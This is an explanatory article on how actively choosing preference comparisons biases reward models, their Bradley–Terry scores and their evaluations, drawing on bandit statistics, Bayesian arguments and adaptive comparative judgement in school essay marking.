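# Biases in reward models and their evaluations when preference data is actively selected

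## What is a reward model, and how are its training comparisons chosen?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses, and the scores are meant to predict which responses people prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to imitate good answers written by people. Labellers then compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and the reward model learns from their judgments. Finally, a training algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the procedure relies on comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers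 than to write an ideal one.

Labels are expensive, especially when the labeller has to be a doctor or another expert. Some developers therefore use an algorithm to choose which comparisons to send for labelling, which is called active learning or active selection. This saves money, but the chosen comparisons do not represent the cases the developer cares about, so averages, confidence intervals and accuracy tests computed from them can be misleading. Statisticians have long studied this problem in other settings. Few researchers have studied it directly in reward models, so many conclusions about reward models are inferred from those settings.

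### From comparisons to scores

A comparison consists of one prompt and two responses and, once someone has labelled it, a judgment of which response is better. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score s(A) and response B the score s(B), the probability that a labeller prefers A is the logistic function of the difference d = s(A) − s(B):

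P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

A reward model is trained to give scores that make the observed judgments as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −ln P(winner preferred to loser), and training lowers the average loss over all comparisons. Suppose the model scores two summaries of a news article at 1.5 and 0.5, which gives the first a 0.73 probability of being preferred. If the labeller prefers it, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The push on the two scores is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, which is 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73 for the surprising one.

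Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these numbers, because only differences between scores are meaningful. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, recommends judging a reward model by its held-out accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour rather than by its raw scores. Calibration is how closely the predicted preference probabilities match how often labellers actually prefer each response.

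Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the labeller preferred. It ignores how far apart the two scores are. Inconsistent labels also limit how high it can go. If labellers prefer A to B only 55 per cent of the time, a reward model with exactly the right scores will still agree with only 55 per cent of the labels on that pair. A comparison like this, whose two responses are almost equally likely to be preferred, is a near-tie. Held-out accuracy therefore depends on how many near-ties the test contains as well as on how good the reward model is.

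### The selection loop

Most active selection for reward models is pool-based, meaning the algorithm picks a few comparisons at a time from a large unlabelled pool. The procedure for picking them is called the acquisition rule. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical loop, which handles prompts in batches of 64.

1. Generate candidates. Thirty different language models answer each prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs per prompt.
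2. Score them. An ensemble of 20 small neural networks, all reading the output of one shared language model, predicts a score for every response. The average over the ensemble serves as the estimate and the spread as a measure of uncertainty.
3. Select. The acquisition rule uses the estimates and their uncertainty to pick one pair per prompt.
4. Label. A judge marks the better response of the pair.
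5. Retrain. The ensemble learns from the new labels together with earlier ones, and the loop moves on to the next batch.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind project, drew 16 responses per prompt from the policy and sent one of the 120 possible pairs for labelling. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, used rules that selected between 125 and 1,000 comparisons per round from 20,000 candidates. In both set-ups, and in that of Melikidze and colleagues, the rule passes over at least 95% of candidates, so it strongly influences what the data look like. All three teams also used machine-generated labels. Asghari and colleagues simulated human choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Melikidze and colleagues used a large language model as judge, and Shen and colleagues treated existing reward models as the ground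 truth.

The loops also differ in whether selection can change the mix of prompts. In the systems of Melikidze and of Asghari, every prompt contributes exactly one comparison, so the mix stays fixed and selection changes which responses appear in the data. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, the rule chooses from one common pool and can take many comparisons from one prompt and none from another, so the mix of topics can change too.

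### Families of acquisition rule

The oldest approach is to select the comparisons whose outcomes the model predicts least confidently. Entropy sampling does this by picking those with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) gives the usual reasoning that if one option beats another with probability 0.9, a few comparisons are enough to establish the order, so the remaining comparisons should be used on pairs with probabilities near 0.5. As a result, the data fill up with near-ties.

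A theoretical example from *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) shows how heavily active selection can concentrate labels on near-ties. Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated score difference from the half-width of its confidence interval. A pair with half-width 0.4 and estimated difference 0.1 gets 0.3. A pair with half-width 1.0 and estimated difference 1.2 gets −0.2 and is not selected, because its winner is already clear despite the wide interval. In the example, 99 of 100 unrelated comparisons have a true score difference of 1, and one has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based only on interval width needs on the order of 10,000 labels to get every winner right, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 200. Roughly half of those go to the one near-tie, which is 1 per cent of the pool.

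However, a predicted probability of 0.5 can mean either that the responses are equally good or that the model does not yet know which is better. Suppose two ensemble members both give one pair a probability of 0.5, while for a second pair one member predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, so entropy sampling treats them alike, even though more labels will teach the model little about the first pair and a good deal about the second. Information-gain rules use this difference. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced the best-known of them, BALD, which selects the pair whose label the plausible versions of the model disagree about most. BALD assigns the first pair a gain of zero and the second a gain of 0.37 (in natural-logarithm units). A related rule that needs less computation, ensemble disagreement, picks the pair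 whose predictions have the highest variance across the ensemble. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) calls it the most common uncertainty-based rule.

Asghari and colleagues use such a variance rule with 100 ensemble members. In one of their examples, the prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative in tone. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" against "Neutral." Disagreement rules thus over-collect pairs that differ in substance and whose merits the model has not yet learned. They can also favour particular sources. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, a rule called InfoMax, which picks the pair with the widest confidence interval on its win probability, drew disproportionately on small, older language models. The researchers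 attribute this to recent large models scoring near the top so consistently that little uncertainty about them remains, while the small ones are erratic.

Experimental design, the branch of statistics about planning measurements, can be used to choose the batch of comparisons that would best determine a reward model's parameters. Shen and colleagues applied it to the last layer of a reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of features. If x is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors and p is the predicted probability that the first response wins, the comparison adds p(1 − p)·xxᵀ to the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals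 little about either player. The factor xxᵀ is larger for pairs whose features differ a lot. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimal design, which selects the batch whose summed matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant grows when the differences are large and point in many directions. In a two-dimensional illustration, this rule spread its choices widely and often compared many points with one common anchor, while entropy sampling stayed among points of similar reward. Design rules therefore over-collect unusual responses and moderately close comparisons.

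Other selection rules come from the dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best option while spending few rounds on poor ones. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random plausible score for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws new scores and picks again. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) obtained its best results with DTS and found large differences in performance between rules. MaxMinLCB, a cautious variant, picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating its toughest rival, then pairs it with that rival. Both rules compare strong responses with each other.

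The newest rules instead look for pairs whose responses differ widely in quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposed that a language model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is very good. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates two meanings of that difference: the gap in capability between the models that wrote the responses, and the gap in quality within a particular pair, which can vary enormously even when the same two models wrote every pair. Melikidze and colleagues used the idea to design two acquisition rules that target the gap within the pair. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) pairs the highest-scoring response in one random draw of plausible scores with the lowest-scoring response in another. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response would beat the other most decisively under the most optimistic estimate that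 the uncertainty allows. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found little advantage over random choice, tested a mixed rule that first keeps the prompts with the most varied answers and then takes the pairs with the largest predicted gap.

Melikidze and colleagues ran several rules for choosing comparisons on the same prompts with the same judge, which scored responses from 1 to 5. Their data therefore show how each rule affects the comparisons collected.

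| Rule | What it seeks | Mean score of preferred response | Mean score of rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing in particular | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 |
| MaxMinLCB | strong responses | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 |
| DTS | strong responses | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 |
| InfoMax | uncertain pairs | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
| DeltaUCB | large quality gaps | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| DRTS | large quality gaps | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 |

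The rules distort the data in opposite directions. MaxMinLCB shrinks the average gap to less than a fifth of its value under random choice, and DRTS nearly triples it. InfoMax also narrows the gap, but it collects mediocre responses, while DTS collects excellent ones. No single correction, such as assuming that actively chosen data are always harder than average, can fit all of these rules. The experiment probably understates the trouble with near-ties, because its labels always favoured the response with the higher judge score, whereas human labellers would disagree on close pairs and add noise to the labels.

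### Selection probabilities and target distributions

A comparison's selection probability is the chance that the acquisition rule picks it at a given step, given the labels collected so far. If a developer draws 500 comparisons at random from 20,000, each has a selection probability of 2.5 per cent. A rule that always takes the highest-ranked pairs gives them a probability of 1 and all others 0. Importance weights can later correct for uneven selection by counting a comparison more if selection made it rarer, but they cannot recover comparisons that had no chance of being selected. Rules with a random element, such as DTS and DRTS, spread the probability more widely, though some pairs may still have almost none.

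The target distribution is the population of comparisons the evaluator wants to learn about, and selection shift is how the chosen comparisons differ in make-up from that population. The size of the shift depends as much on the target as on the selection rule, and there are at least three candidate targets in reward model research.

The most readily available distribution for evaluation is the original prompt pool, with responses generated in some fixed way. Asghari and colleagues put 202,000 prompts in random order, trained on 200,000 of them, and kept 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Because the order was random, the final evaluation prompts represent the pool well, regardless of how the acquisition rule affected the training data.

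User traffic is a different population from that pool, in which each prompt is unique. A question that thousands of people ask every day would appear once in the pool and thousands of times in traffic. Traffic also raises the question of whose preferences the reward model should represent. The basic Bradley–Terry model assumes that all labellers share the same underlying scores, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring real differences between labellers can bias the reward model. They leave open whether to target average preferences, those of a subgroup, or those of each individual.

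As training pushes the policy towards high scores, it produces responses that were rare or absent in the original data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses is inconsistent for the updated policy, meaning that even with unlimited labels on the old responses, its estimates may not converge to the correct values for the new ones. Asghari and colleagues draw new candidates from the current policy, which keeps the pool close to what the policy now produces, but the acquisition rule still determines which of these pairs labellers judge.

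Even without active selection, a reward model's accuracy depends on how well its training data matches the target distribution. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on comparisons from one of them, UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended on how well the training comparisons connected with the target distribution and on how large a score margin they taught. The model trained on SHP, the dataset with the best connection, was less accurate than the one trained on UltraFeedback, whose margins were substantially larger. An acquisition rule can change both properties at once, for instance by widening margins while leaving whole regions of the target distribution uncovered.

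### Where selection can do harm

Actively selecting comparisons can bias a reward model's fitted scores. A single score per response cannot reproduce real preferences exactly, so the best-fitting scores depend on which comparisons the data contain. If it could, changing the mix of comparisons would mainly affect the scores' precision. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021), which covers machine learning in general, reports that this bias can hurt simple models such as linear regression and can help large neural networks by reducing overfitting. Reward models are large neural networks, but that alone does not establish that the bias helps them.

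Active selection can also make the stated uncertainty unreliable. Standard confidence intervals assume that earlier answers did not influence which questions came later, and retraining the model during data collection breaks that assumption. To address this problem, Zhao and Jun's theoretical algorithm first builds a list of comparisons adaptively, then has labellers judge the whole list again and fits the final model only to the new labels. Their simpler algorithm, meant for practical use, skips the second labelling and so lacks the theoretical algorithm's guarantee. Liu and colleagues describe valid inference from adaptively collected preferences as a largely open problem.

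Selection can also affect the test set. If a developer sets aside a tenth of the actively chosen comparisons for testing, the reward model will not have seen them, but they will have the same selection shift as the training data. Near-ties in the test set will make the model look worse than it is on the prompt pool, and wide quality gaps will make it look better. The selection studies described here avoided this by testing on separate material. Asghari and colleagues used their 1,000 reserved prompts, Shen and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each, and Melikidze and colleagues used a public benchmark.

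## How can choosing data by past answers bias an estimate?

Active selection can bias an estimate in two ways. Selection shift changes which cases the data contain, and it can happen even if the acquisition rule doesn't use labels. Adaptivity bias arises when earlier labels influence which labels are collected next, and it can distort an estimate even when the mix of cases is right.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often labellers prefer the longer of two responses. They prefer it 50 per cent of the time on coding prompts and 70 per cent of the time on everyday questions. The pool contains equal numbers of each, so the right answer is 60 per cent. If the acquisition rule favours long texts, 80 per cent of the labelled comparisons might be about coding, and the average would be 54 per cent. The labels did not influence which comparisons were chosen, and collecting ten times as many in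 the same way would still give 54 per cent. The rates for each kind of prompt are still correct, so the developer can recover the 60 per cent figure by weighting the two kinds equally. Selection shift also affects measures of model error. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* found that the average loss on actively chosen images overstated the loss on the whole pool, because the rule favoured the hardest images.

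Reweighting the two kinds of prompt does not remove adaptivity bias. If the developer uses the coding labels collected so far to decide whether to collect another, the number of labels depends on their results. The average for coding prompts can then be biased, even though every label is an honest judgment of a typical coding comparison.

### Why averages can come out too low

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, studied a simple form of this problem outside reward modelling. An analyst has several options, such as medical treatments, each with an unknown mean outcome. In every round, a rule looks at the results so far, picks one option and observes one new outcome. At the end, the analyst averages the outcomes for each option. Nie and colleagues proved that the expected average is never above the true mean if the rule meets two conditions:

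- **Exploit.** If the rule would pick an option with a given average so far, it would also pick that option with a higher average, all else being equal.
- **Independence of Irrelevant Options.** When the rule does not pick an option, that option's past results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

An option's expected average equals its true mean only if the number of times the rule picks it does not depend on its results. With only two options, Exploit alone is enough. Many standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions, including the greedy rule, which always picks the option with the highest average so far.

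The bias arises because these rules collect more data on an option after lucky early results than after unlucky ones. When an option's early results are better than its true mean, the rule samples it more, and the new results tend to pull its average back down. When the early results are worse, the rule samples other options instead, and the low average remains uncorrected.

A three-round example from Nie and colleagues shows the effect exactly. Every outcome is 1 (success) or 0 (failure), and the two options succeed with probabilities m1 and m2. The greedy rule tries each option once, then uses the third round to retry the one that did better, or option 1 if they tie. When m1 and m2 are both 0.5, the four possible pairs of first results are equally likely.

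| First result, option 1 | First result, option 2 | Third draw goes to | Expected final average, option 1 | Expected final average, option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | option 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | option 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | option 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | option 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Mean of the four cases** | | | **0.4375** | **0.4375** |

Both averages fall short of 0.5 by 0.0625. Option 1's whole shortfall comes from the case where it fails and option 2 succeeds, which occurs a quarter of the time. In that case, a second draw of option 1 would have raised its expected average from 0 to 0.25. In general, the case has probability (1 − m1)m2 and the missing draw would have added m1/2 on average, so the bias is −½·m1(1 − m1)m2. The same case lowers option 2's average because the extra draw dilutes its lucky first result, which gives a bias of −½·m2(1 − m2)(1 − m1).

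Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula that holds for any way of picking options:

bias = −Cov(average, number of draws) / expected number of draws

The covariance is positive if the average tends to be high when there are many draws. In the three-round example, option 1 has an expected 0.875 successes in an expected 1.75 draws, a ratio of exactly 0.5, so the individual results are sound. The bias appears when the analyst divides each run's total by a number of draws that depends on the results. The covariance here is about 0.109, and dividing it by 1.75 gives the 0.0625 shortfall.

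The bias can be large in small samples. Nie and colleagues simulated two options with true means of 1.0 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After eight draws, the bias was −0.29 under the greedy rule and −0.25 under a variant that picks at random a tenth of the time. Both biases are at least as large as the 0.25 difference between the true means. With many draws, the random variant's bias essentially disappeared, but the greedy rule's was still −0.2 after 1,000 draws, because the rule can permanently stop choosing an option after a few bad results. The theorem is about averages over many repetitions, so the estimates from any one dataset can be too high or too low. In simulations with five options and four rules, at least three of the five averages were too low in 59 to 74 per cent of runs.

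Nie and colleagues also tested a simple remedy in which they took two samples each time and let only one influence later choices. The average of the other samples is unbiased, but it uses only half the data, and its mean squared error in the small-sample simulations was 1 to 35 per cent higher than the ordinary average's.

### Stopping, choosing and reanalysing

The theorem applies when the analyst chooses the option and the number of rounds in advance. Shin and colleagues call the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners, because analysts often decide when to stop and which option to report after seeing the data. Both decisions can bias the estimate upwards. For example, if an analyst keeps drawing from an option with a success rate of 0.5 and stops at the first success, the expected average is 0.69.

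Choosing which option to report can also bias an estimate. In the three-round example, an analyst who reports only the higher of the two final averages will report 0.6875 on average, although each option's expected final average is 0.4375. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this effect, known as the winner's curse, and explain that the best-looking option differs from one run to the next. When an algorithm combines adaptive sampling, stopping and choosing, the overall bias can be positive or negative. Shin and colleagues proved that for the widely studied algorithm lil' UCB, the average of the option it recommends is always biased upward.

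The winner's curse can also arise when the data were collected at random. Suppose a developer tests 20 reward models on the same 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 75 per cent. If their errors were independent, the best score would average about 77.6 per cent. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because a shared test set makes the models' errors similar. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) discusses data snooping, in which analysts choose a model or hypothesis after looking at the data. Unlike in adaptive collection, the analyst's choices affect which results get reported but not the labels. A new random test set would give a fair estimate for the winning reward model, but it would not correct the bias in averages from an earlier adaptive experiment.

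### Why the sign can change in preference learning

Many acquisition rules for reward models do not satisfy the Exploit condition. A rule that selects near-ties, such as Zhao and Jun's, stops labelling a pair once one response is clearly ahead. A lucky run of wins for one response can therefore end the labelling before further labels offset it.

For example, suppose labellers prefer response A to response B with probability 0.7, and the rule is to ask two labellers, then a third only if the first two disagree.

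- Both prefer A in 49 per cent of cases, and A's recorded win rate is 1.
- Both prefer B in 9 per cent of cases, and A's recorded win rate is 0.
- They disagree in 42 per cent of cases. After the third label, A's expected win rate is 0.567.

The overall expected win rate is 0.728, which is too high by 0.028. If A's true probability p were 0.3, the expected win rate would be 0.272, too low by the same amount. In general, the bias is p(1 − p)(2p − 1)/3, which is zero for an exact tie and otherwise pushes the win rate away from 0.5. Seeking near-ties in this example therefore makes the better response look better than it is. The bias has the opposite sign for B, since every win for A is a loss for B, so it would make little sense to claim that preference data are biased downwards in general.

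The dueling bandit rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested come closer to Exploit, because they tend to pick a winning response again. But the theorem does not directly apply to them, because it assumes that each option has a fixed mean, and a response's chance of winning depends on its opponent. Independence of Irrelevant Options is also likely to fail, because a reward model uses the same parameters for every response. A label on one pair can therefore change the predicted scores of many other responses, and with them which responses the rule picks next. The effect on fitted Bradley–Terry scores needs separate analysis.

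Linear regression is a closer parallel, since it also fits shared parameters to features. Deshpande, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2020), in *Online Debiasing for Adaptively Collected High-dimensional Data*, explain that an ordinary least-squares estimate equals the true parameters plus a term that combines the inputs with the random noise in the outcomes. This term averages to zero if the analyst fixes the inputs in advance, but it may not if earlier outcomes determine later inputs, because those inputs then depend on the earlier noise. The estimate can be biased at any given sample size and still approach the true parameters as the data grow.

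In one simulation, Deshpande and colleagues fitted a model with 600 parameters to 500 random observations, then collected 500 more from cases where the model predicted high outcomes. They estimated the parameters with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks most of them to zero, and applied a standard correction for the shrinkage. The estimates still had considerable bias because the correction did not account for the adaptive second batch. The simulation shows how the bias can spread through shared parameters, but it does not indicate how large the bias would be in a reward model, because the simulated outcomes were continuous measurements.

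### The Bayesian reply

Some Bayesian statisticians argue that none of this should change the analysis. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* traces the argument to MacKay (1992), who noted the bias from selective sampling but dismissed it by appealing to the likelihood principle. Under this principle, the data provide information about unknown quantities only through the likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of those quantities.

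When a rule picks each comparison using only earlier data, the probability of the whole record is a product over all steps t:

P(record | scores) = ∏ P(pair t | earlier record) × P(label t | pair t, scores)

The first factor describes how the rule picks the pair. It does not contain the unknown scores, so it does not affect which scores fit best or the posterior distribution, which is what a Bayesian believes about the scores after seeing the data. The rest is the ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood, as if the developer had planned every comparison in advance. Standard reward model training already maximises this likelihood, so adaptive selection is not by itself a reason to change the loss.

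Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, use this form of the likelihood to rank students' essays from adaptively chosen comparisons. They prove that the posterior converges to the true scores if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, each choice depends only on past data, and every pair keeps receiving some minimum share of the comparisons. They meet the last condition by picking some pairs at random. The proof assumes a fixed set of essays, which is far from the setting of a reward model that learns from thousands of prompts and may see each pair only once.

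The Bayesian argument depends on several conditions, including that the rule not use information about preferences that is missing from the record. If labellers skip pairs they find difficult, for example, the presence of a label is evidence about the scores, and the first factor no longer drops out.

The analysis must also include all the data. In the example with two or three labellers, if a developer discarded every pair on which the first two agreed, A's expected win rate in the remaining data would be 0.567 instead of 0.7. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a similar case studied by Mandel and Rinott, in which an analyst estimates a success rate only from experiments with at least two successes. If all the experiments share one success rate, a Bayesian has to account for this filter.

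Finally, the model must be correct. In the abstract of *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay warns that his selection criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, "which may prove to be their main weakness". *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* raises the same objection to the likelihood argument and adds that the likelihood principle is controversial. Bradley–Terry reward models are not exactly correct, so the choice of comparisons still affects their fitted scores.

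Even when all the conditions hold, the likelihood argument does not make estimates unbiased. In the three-round example, the maximum-likelihood estimate of option 1's success rate is its average, which still has a bias of −0.0625. The posterior mean under a uniform prior is less biased, but it still averages about 0.49 when both true rates are 0.5. It is correct on average only across many experiments whose true rates vary as the prior assumes. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) studies the related problem of estimating the effect of the treatment that looked best, and reports that whether selection causes bias depends on the prior.

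Bayesian intervals have a similar limitation. If the model and prior are right, a 95 per cent posterior interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. But if the experiment were repeated with the same true value, the intervals might not contain it 95 per cent of the time. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) considers analysts who single out a group, such as one school among many, because of its results. Even with an accurate prior, standard Bayesian intervals can contain the true value too rarely for some of the selected groups.

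## What does adaptive pairing do to Bradley–Terry scores?

The best evidence on how adaptive selection affects fitted Bradley–Terry scores comes from school assessment. In comparative judgement, examiners read two essays at a time and decide which is better, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a score for each essay. Adaptive comparative judgement uses the results so far to pair essays of similar estimated quality, much as some acquisition rules select near-ties. Pairing essays this way can greatly exaggerate both the differences between them and the apparent reliability of their scores.

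### How the method measures its own reliability

A research project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed the adaptive method between 2004 and 2010. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes its main trial, in which 28 judges compared 357 design and technology portfolios. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round. For the next three rounds it used Swiss pairing, a chess tournament system that matches competitors with the same number of wins. After that, it refitted the scores every round and looked for pairs whose scores were about 0.67 apart. With that gap, the better portfolio should win two times in three, and the comparison provides 90 per cent as much information as an even match.

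The trial ended after 17 rounds with a scale separation reliability (SSR) of 0.95. The SSR estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality:

SSR = (V − E) / V

Here V is the variance of the fitted scores and E is the average of their squared standard errors. The portfolio scores had a standard deviation of almost 3, so V was about 8.9. The typical standard error was 0.67, so E was about 0.45 and the SSR was 0.95.

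*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) contrasts the SSR with true reliability, the squared correlation between fitted and true scores. Researchers can calculate true reliability only in simulations, where they know the true scores. They can calculate the SSR without the true scores because V and E both come from the fitted model. So if the pairing method stretches the scores apart, V grows and the SSR can rise even if the ranking has not improved.

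### High reliability from random judgments

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reported simulations in which adaptive pairing produced scale separation reliability (SSR) values above 0.8 from random data. Random judgments contain no information about quality, so the SSR should have been close to zero.

As a simplified example, suppose judges toss a coin for every comparison, and one essay happens to win 9 out of 12. If its opponents all have the same score, the Bradley–Terry model places it ln(9/3), or 1.1, above them. Under random pairing, the opponents' scores average about 0, so the essay scores about 1.1. Under adaptive pairing, its early wins lead to it being paired with higher-scoring opponents. If those opponents score 1.0, the same nine wins give it a score of 2.1. The opponents' high scores are also due to luck, so the errors compound.

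Alastair Pollitt, who had helped develop the method, objected that the simulations did not represent real assessments. Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello therefore ran a test with 150 essays from the GCSE English exam, which pupils in England take at 16. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, who later reanalysed the data, describe three sets of comparisons:

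- Eighteen examiners compared all 150 essays in adaptively chosen pairs, with an average of 14.4 judgments per essay.
- Seventeen examiners compared 20 of the essays in an all-play-all design. Because two examiners' results were missing, each essay met 17 of the other 19.
- Sixteen new examiners compared all 150 essays in random pairs, with an average of 13.3 judgments per essay.

*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reported an SSR of 0.97 for the adaptive comparisons. The all-play-all comparisons put the value at 0.82, and the random comparisons gave 0.70. Some of the adaptive method's advantage over random pairing may therefore have been real, although the two groups of examiners were different. But the random scores correlated slightly better with the Principal Examiner's marks, so the adaptive scores were no more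 valid by that test.

Adaptive pairing stretched the fitted scores to a standard deviation of 4.65 in the adaptive study, compared with 1.52 when Bramley and Vitello combined all the data. An essay one standard deviation above the average would beat an average essay 99 per cent of the time under the adaptive scores, but 82 per cent of the time under the combined scores. The adaptive study's SSR of 0.97 implies an average squared standard error of about 0.65. With the same standard errors and the spread of the combined data, the SSR would have been only about 0.7.

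### How the assessment platforms responded

Digital Assess, the company that ran the original software, saw a similar problem in a study for the International Baccalaureate. Two teams of judges ranked the same essays. The SSR was 0.95, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.64. If both teams were equally reliable and judged by the same standard, that correlation would be an estimate of reliability. The inflation was smaller in two mathematics studies that Kimbell cites, which used the same algorithm and had correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 with an SSR of about 0.9.

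Rangel-Smith and Lynch investigated the problem for the company with simulations of 100 items. According to Kimbell, they found that the SSR was biased during the first ten rounds in every condition, and that adaptive pairing also inflated it when judges were inconsistent. They recommended pairing items 1.5 to 2.5 apart instead of 0.67, and trusting the SSR only after 15 rounds for a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds for a gap of 2.5.

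Using the wider gaps sacrifices much of the efficiency that adaptive pairing is meant to provide. A comparison at a gap of 1.5 gives about 60 per cent as much information as an even match, and one at 2.5 gives 28 per cent. Bramley told Kimbell in 2020 that a gap of 1.5 was sensible, but questioned whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile when random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more judging.

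RM Education bought the algorithm and adopted the recommendations in its product, RM Compare. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive system. In its current guidance, *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, RM Compare accepts that the inflation was real and recommends an SSR of at least 0.8 for important decisions, up from 0.7. It also suggests planning for about ten comparisons per item, the number Kinnear, Jones and Davies arrived at from 101 datasets in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*.

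Ten comparisons is fewer than the earlier recommendations. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended 12 to 15 rounds before trusting the SSR, and *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41 comparisons per item, based on simulations with mostly random pairing. RM Compare also suggests watching the SSR during judging and adding rounds only if it has not reached the target. Like the stopping rules in the previous section, this could add further upward bias.

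### Why the usual corrections fail

An essay that wins all its comparisons has no finite maximum-likelihood score, because raising its score always improves the fit. Analysts usually solve this by adding a penalty that pulls scores towards the middle. Hamilton and Tawn tested four penalties on simulated assessments, each with 100 items and 1,000 comparisons over 20 rounds. The true scores had a standard deviation of 2 and followed a normal, two-peaked or skewed distribution. For each distribution, they simulated 1,000 assessments with random pairing and 1,000 with Swiss pairing.

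All four penalties worked well with random pairing. With Swiss pairing, all four made strong items look too strong and weak items too weak. Only the α-adjustment kept the errors small and gave a good estimate of the true standard deviation.

The difference between the α-adjustment and the ε-adjustment helps explain the result. The ε-adjustment, the most common penalty in this field, depends on an item's share of wins. At its usual strength of 0.3, it counts 20 wins out of 20 as 19.7 and leaves 10 out of 20 unchanged. But Swiss pairing gives strong items strong opponents, so even an excellent essay may win only about half its comparisons and receive almost no correction. The α-adjustment uses the item's predicted chance of beating every other item, including those it was never compared with. If an essay has won 10 out of 20 but its predicted chance of winning averages 90 per cent across all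 the other items, an α-adjustment of 0.3 counts its wins as 9.76.

The other two penalties were the dummy-item method, which adds a fraction of a win and a loss against an imaginary average essay, and Firth's method, a general bias correction based on Fisher information. Hamilton and Tawn also applied all four to the GCSE data. The table gives the standard deviation of the fitted scores.

| Method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
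|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | not available | 1.52 |
| Firth | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment (0.3) | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item (0.25) | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment (0.3) | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment (0.5) | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The penalised estimates from the combined data agree fairly well, ranging from 1.24 to 1.45. For the adaptive pairs, only the stronger α-adjustment gives a value in that range, but it shrinks the scores from the random pairs too much. The right strength of adjustment therefore depends on how adaptive the pairing was, which an analyst may not know.

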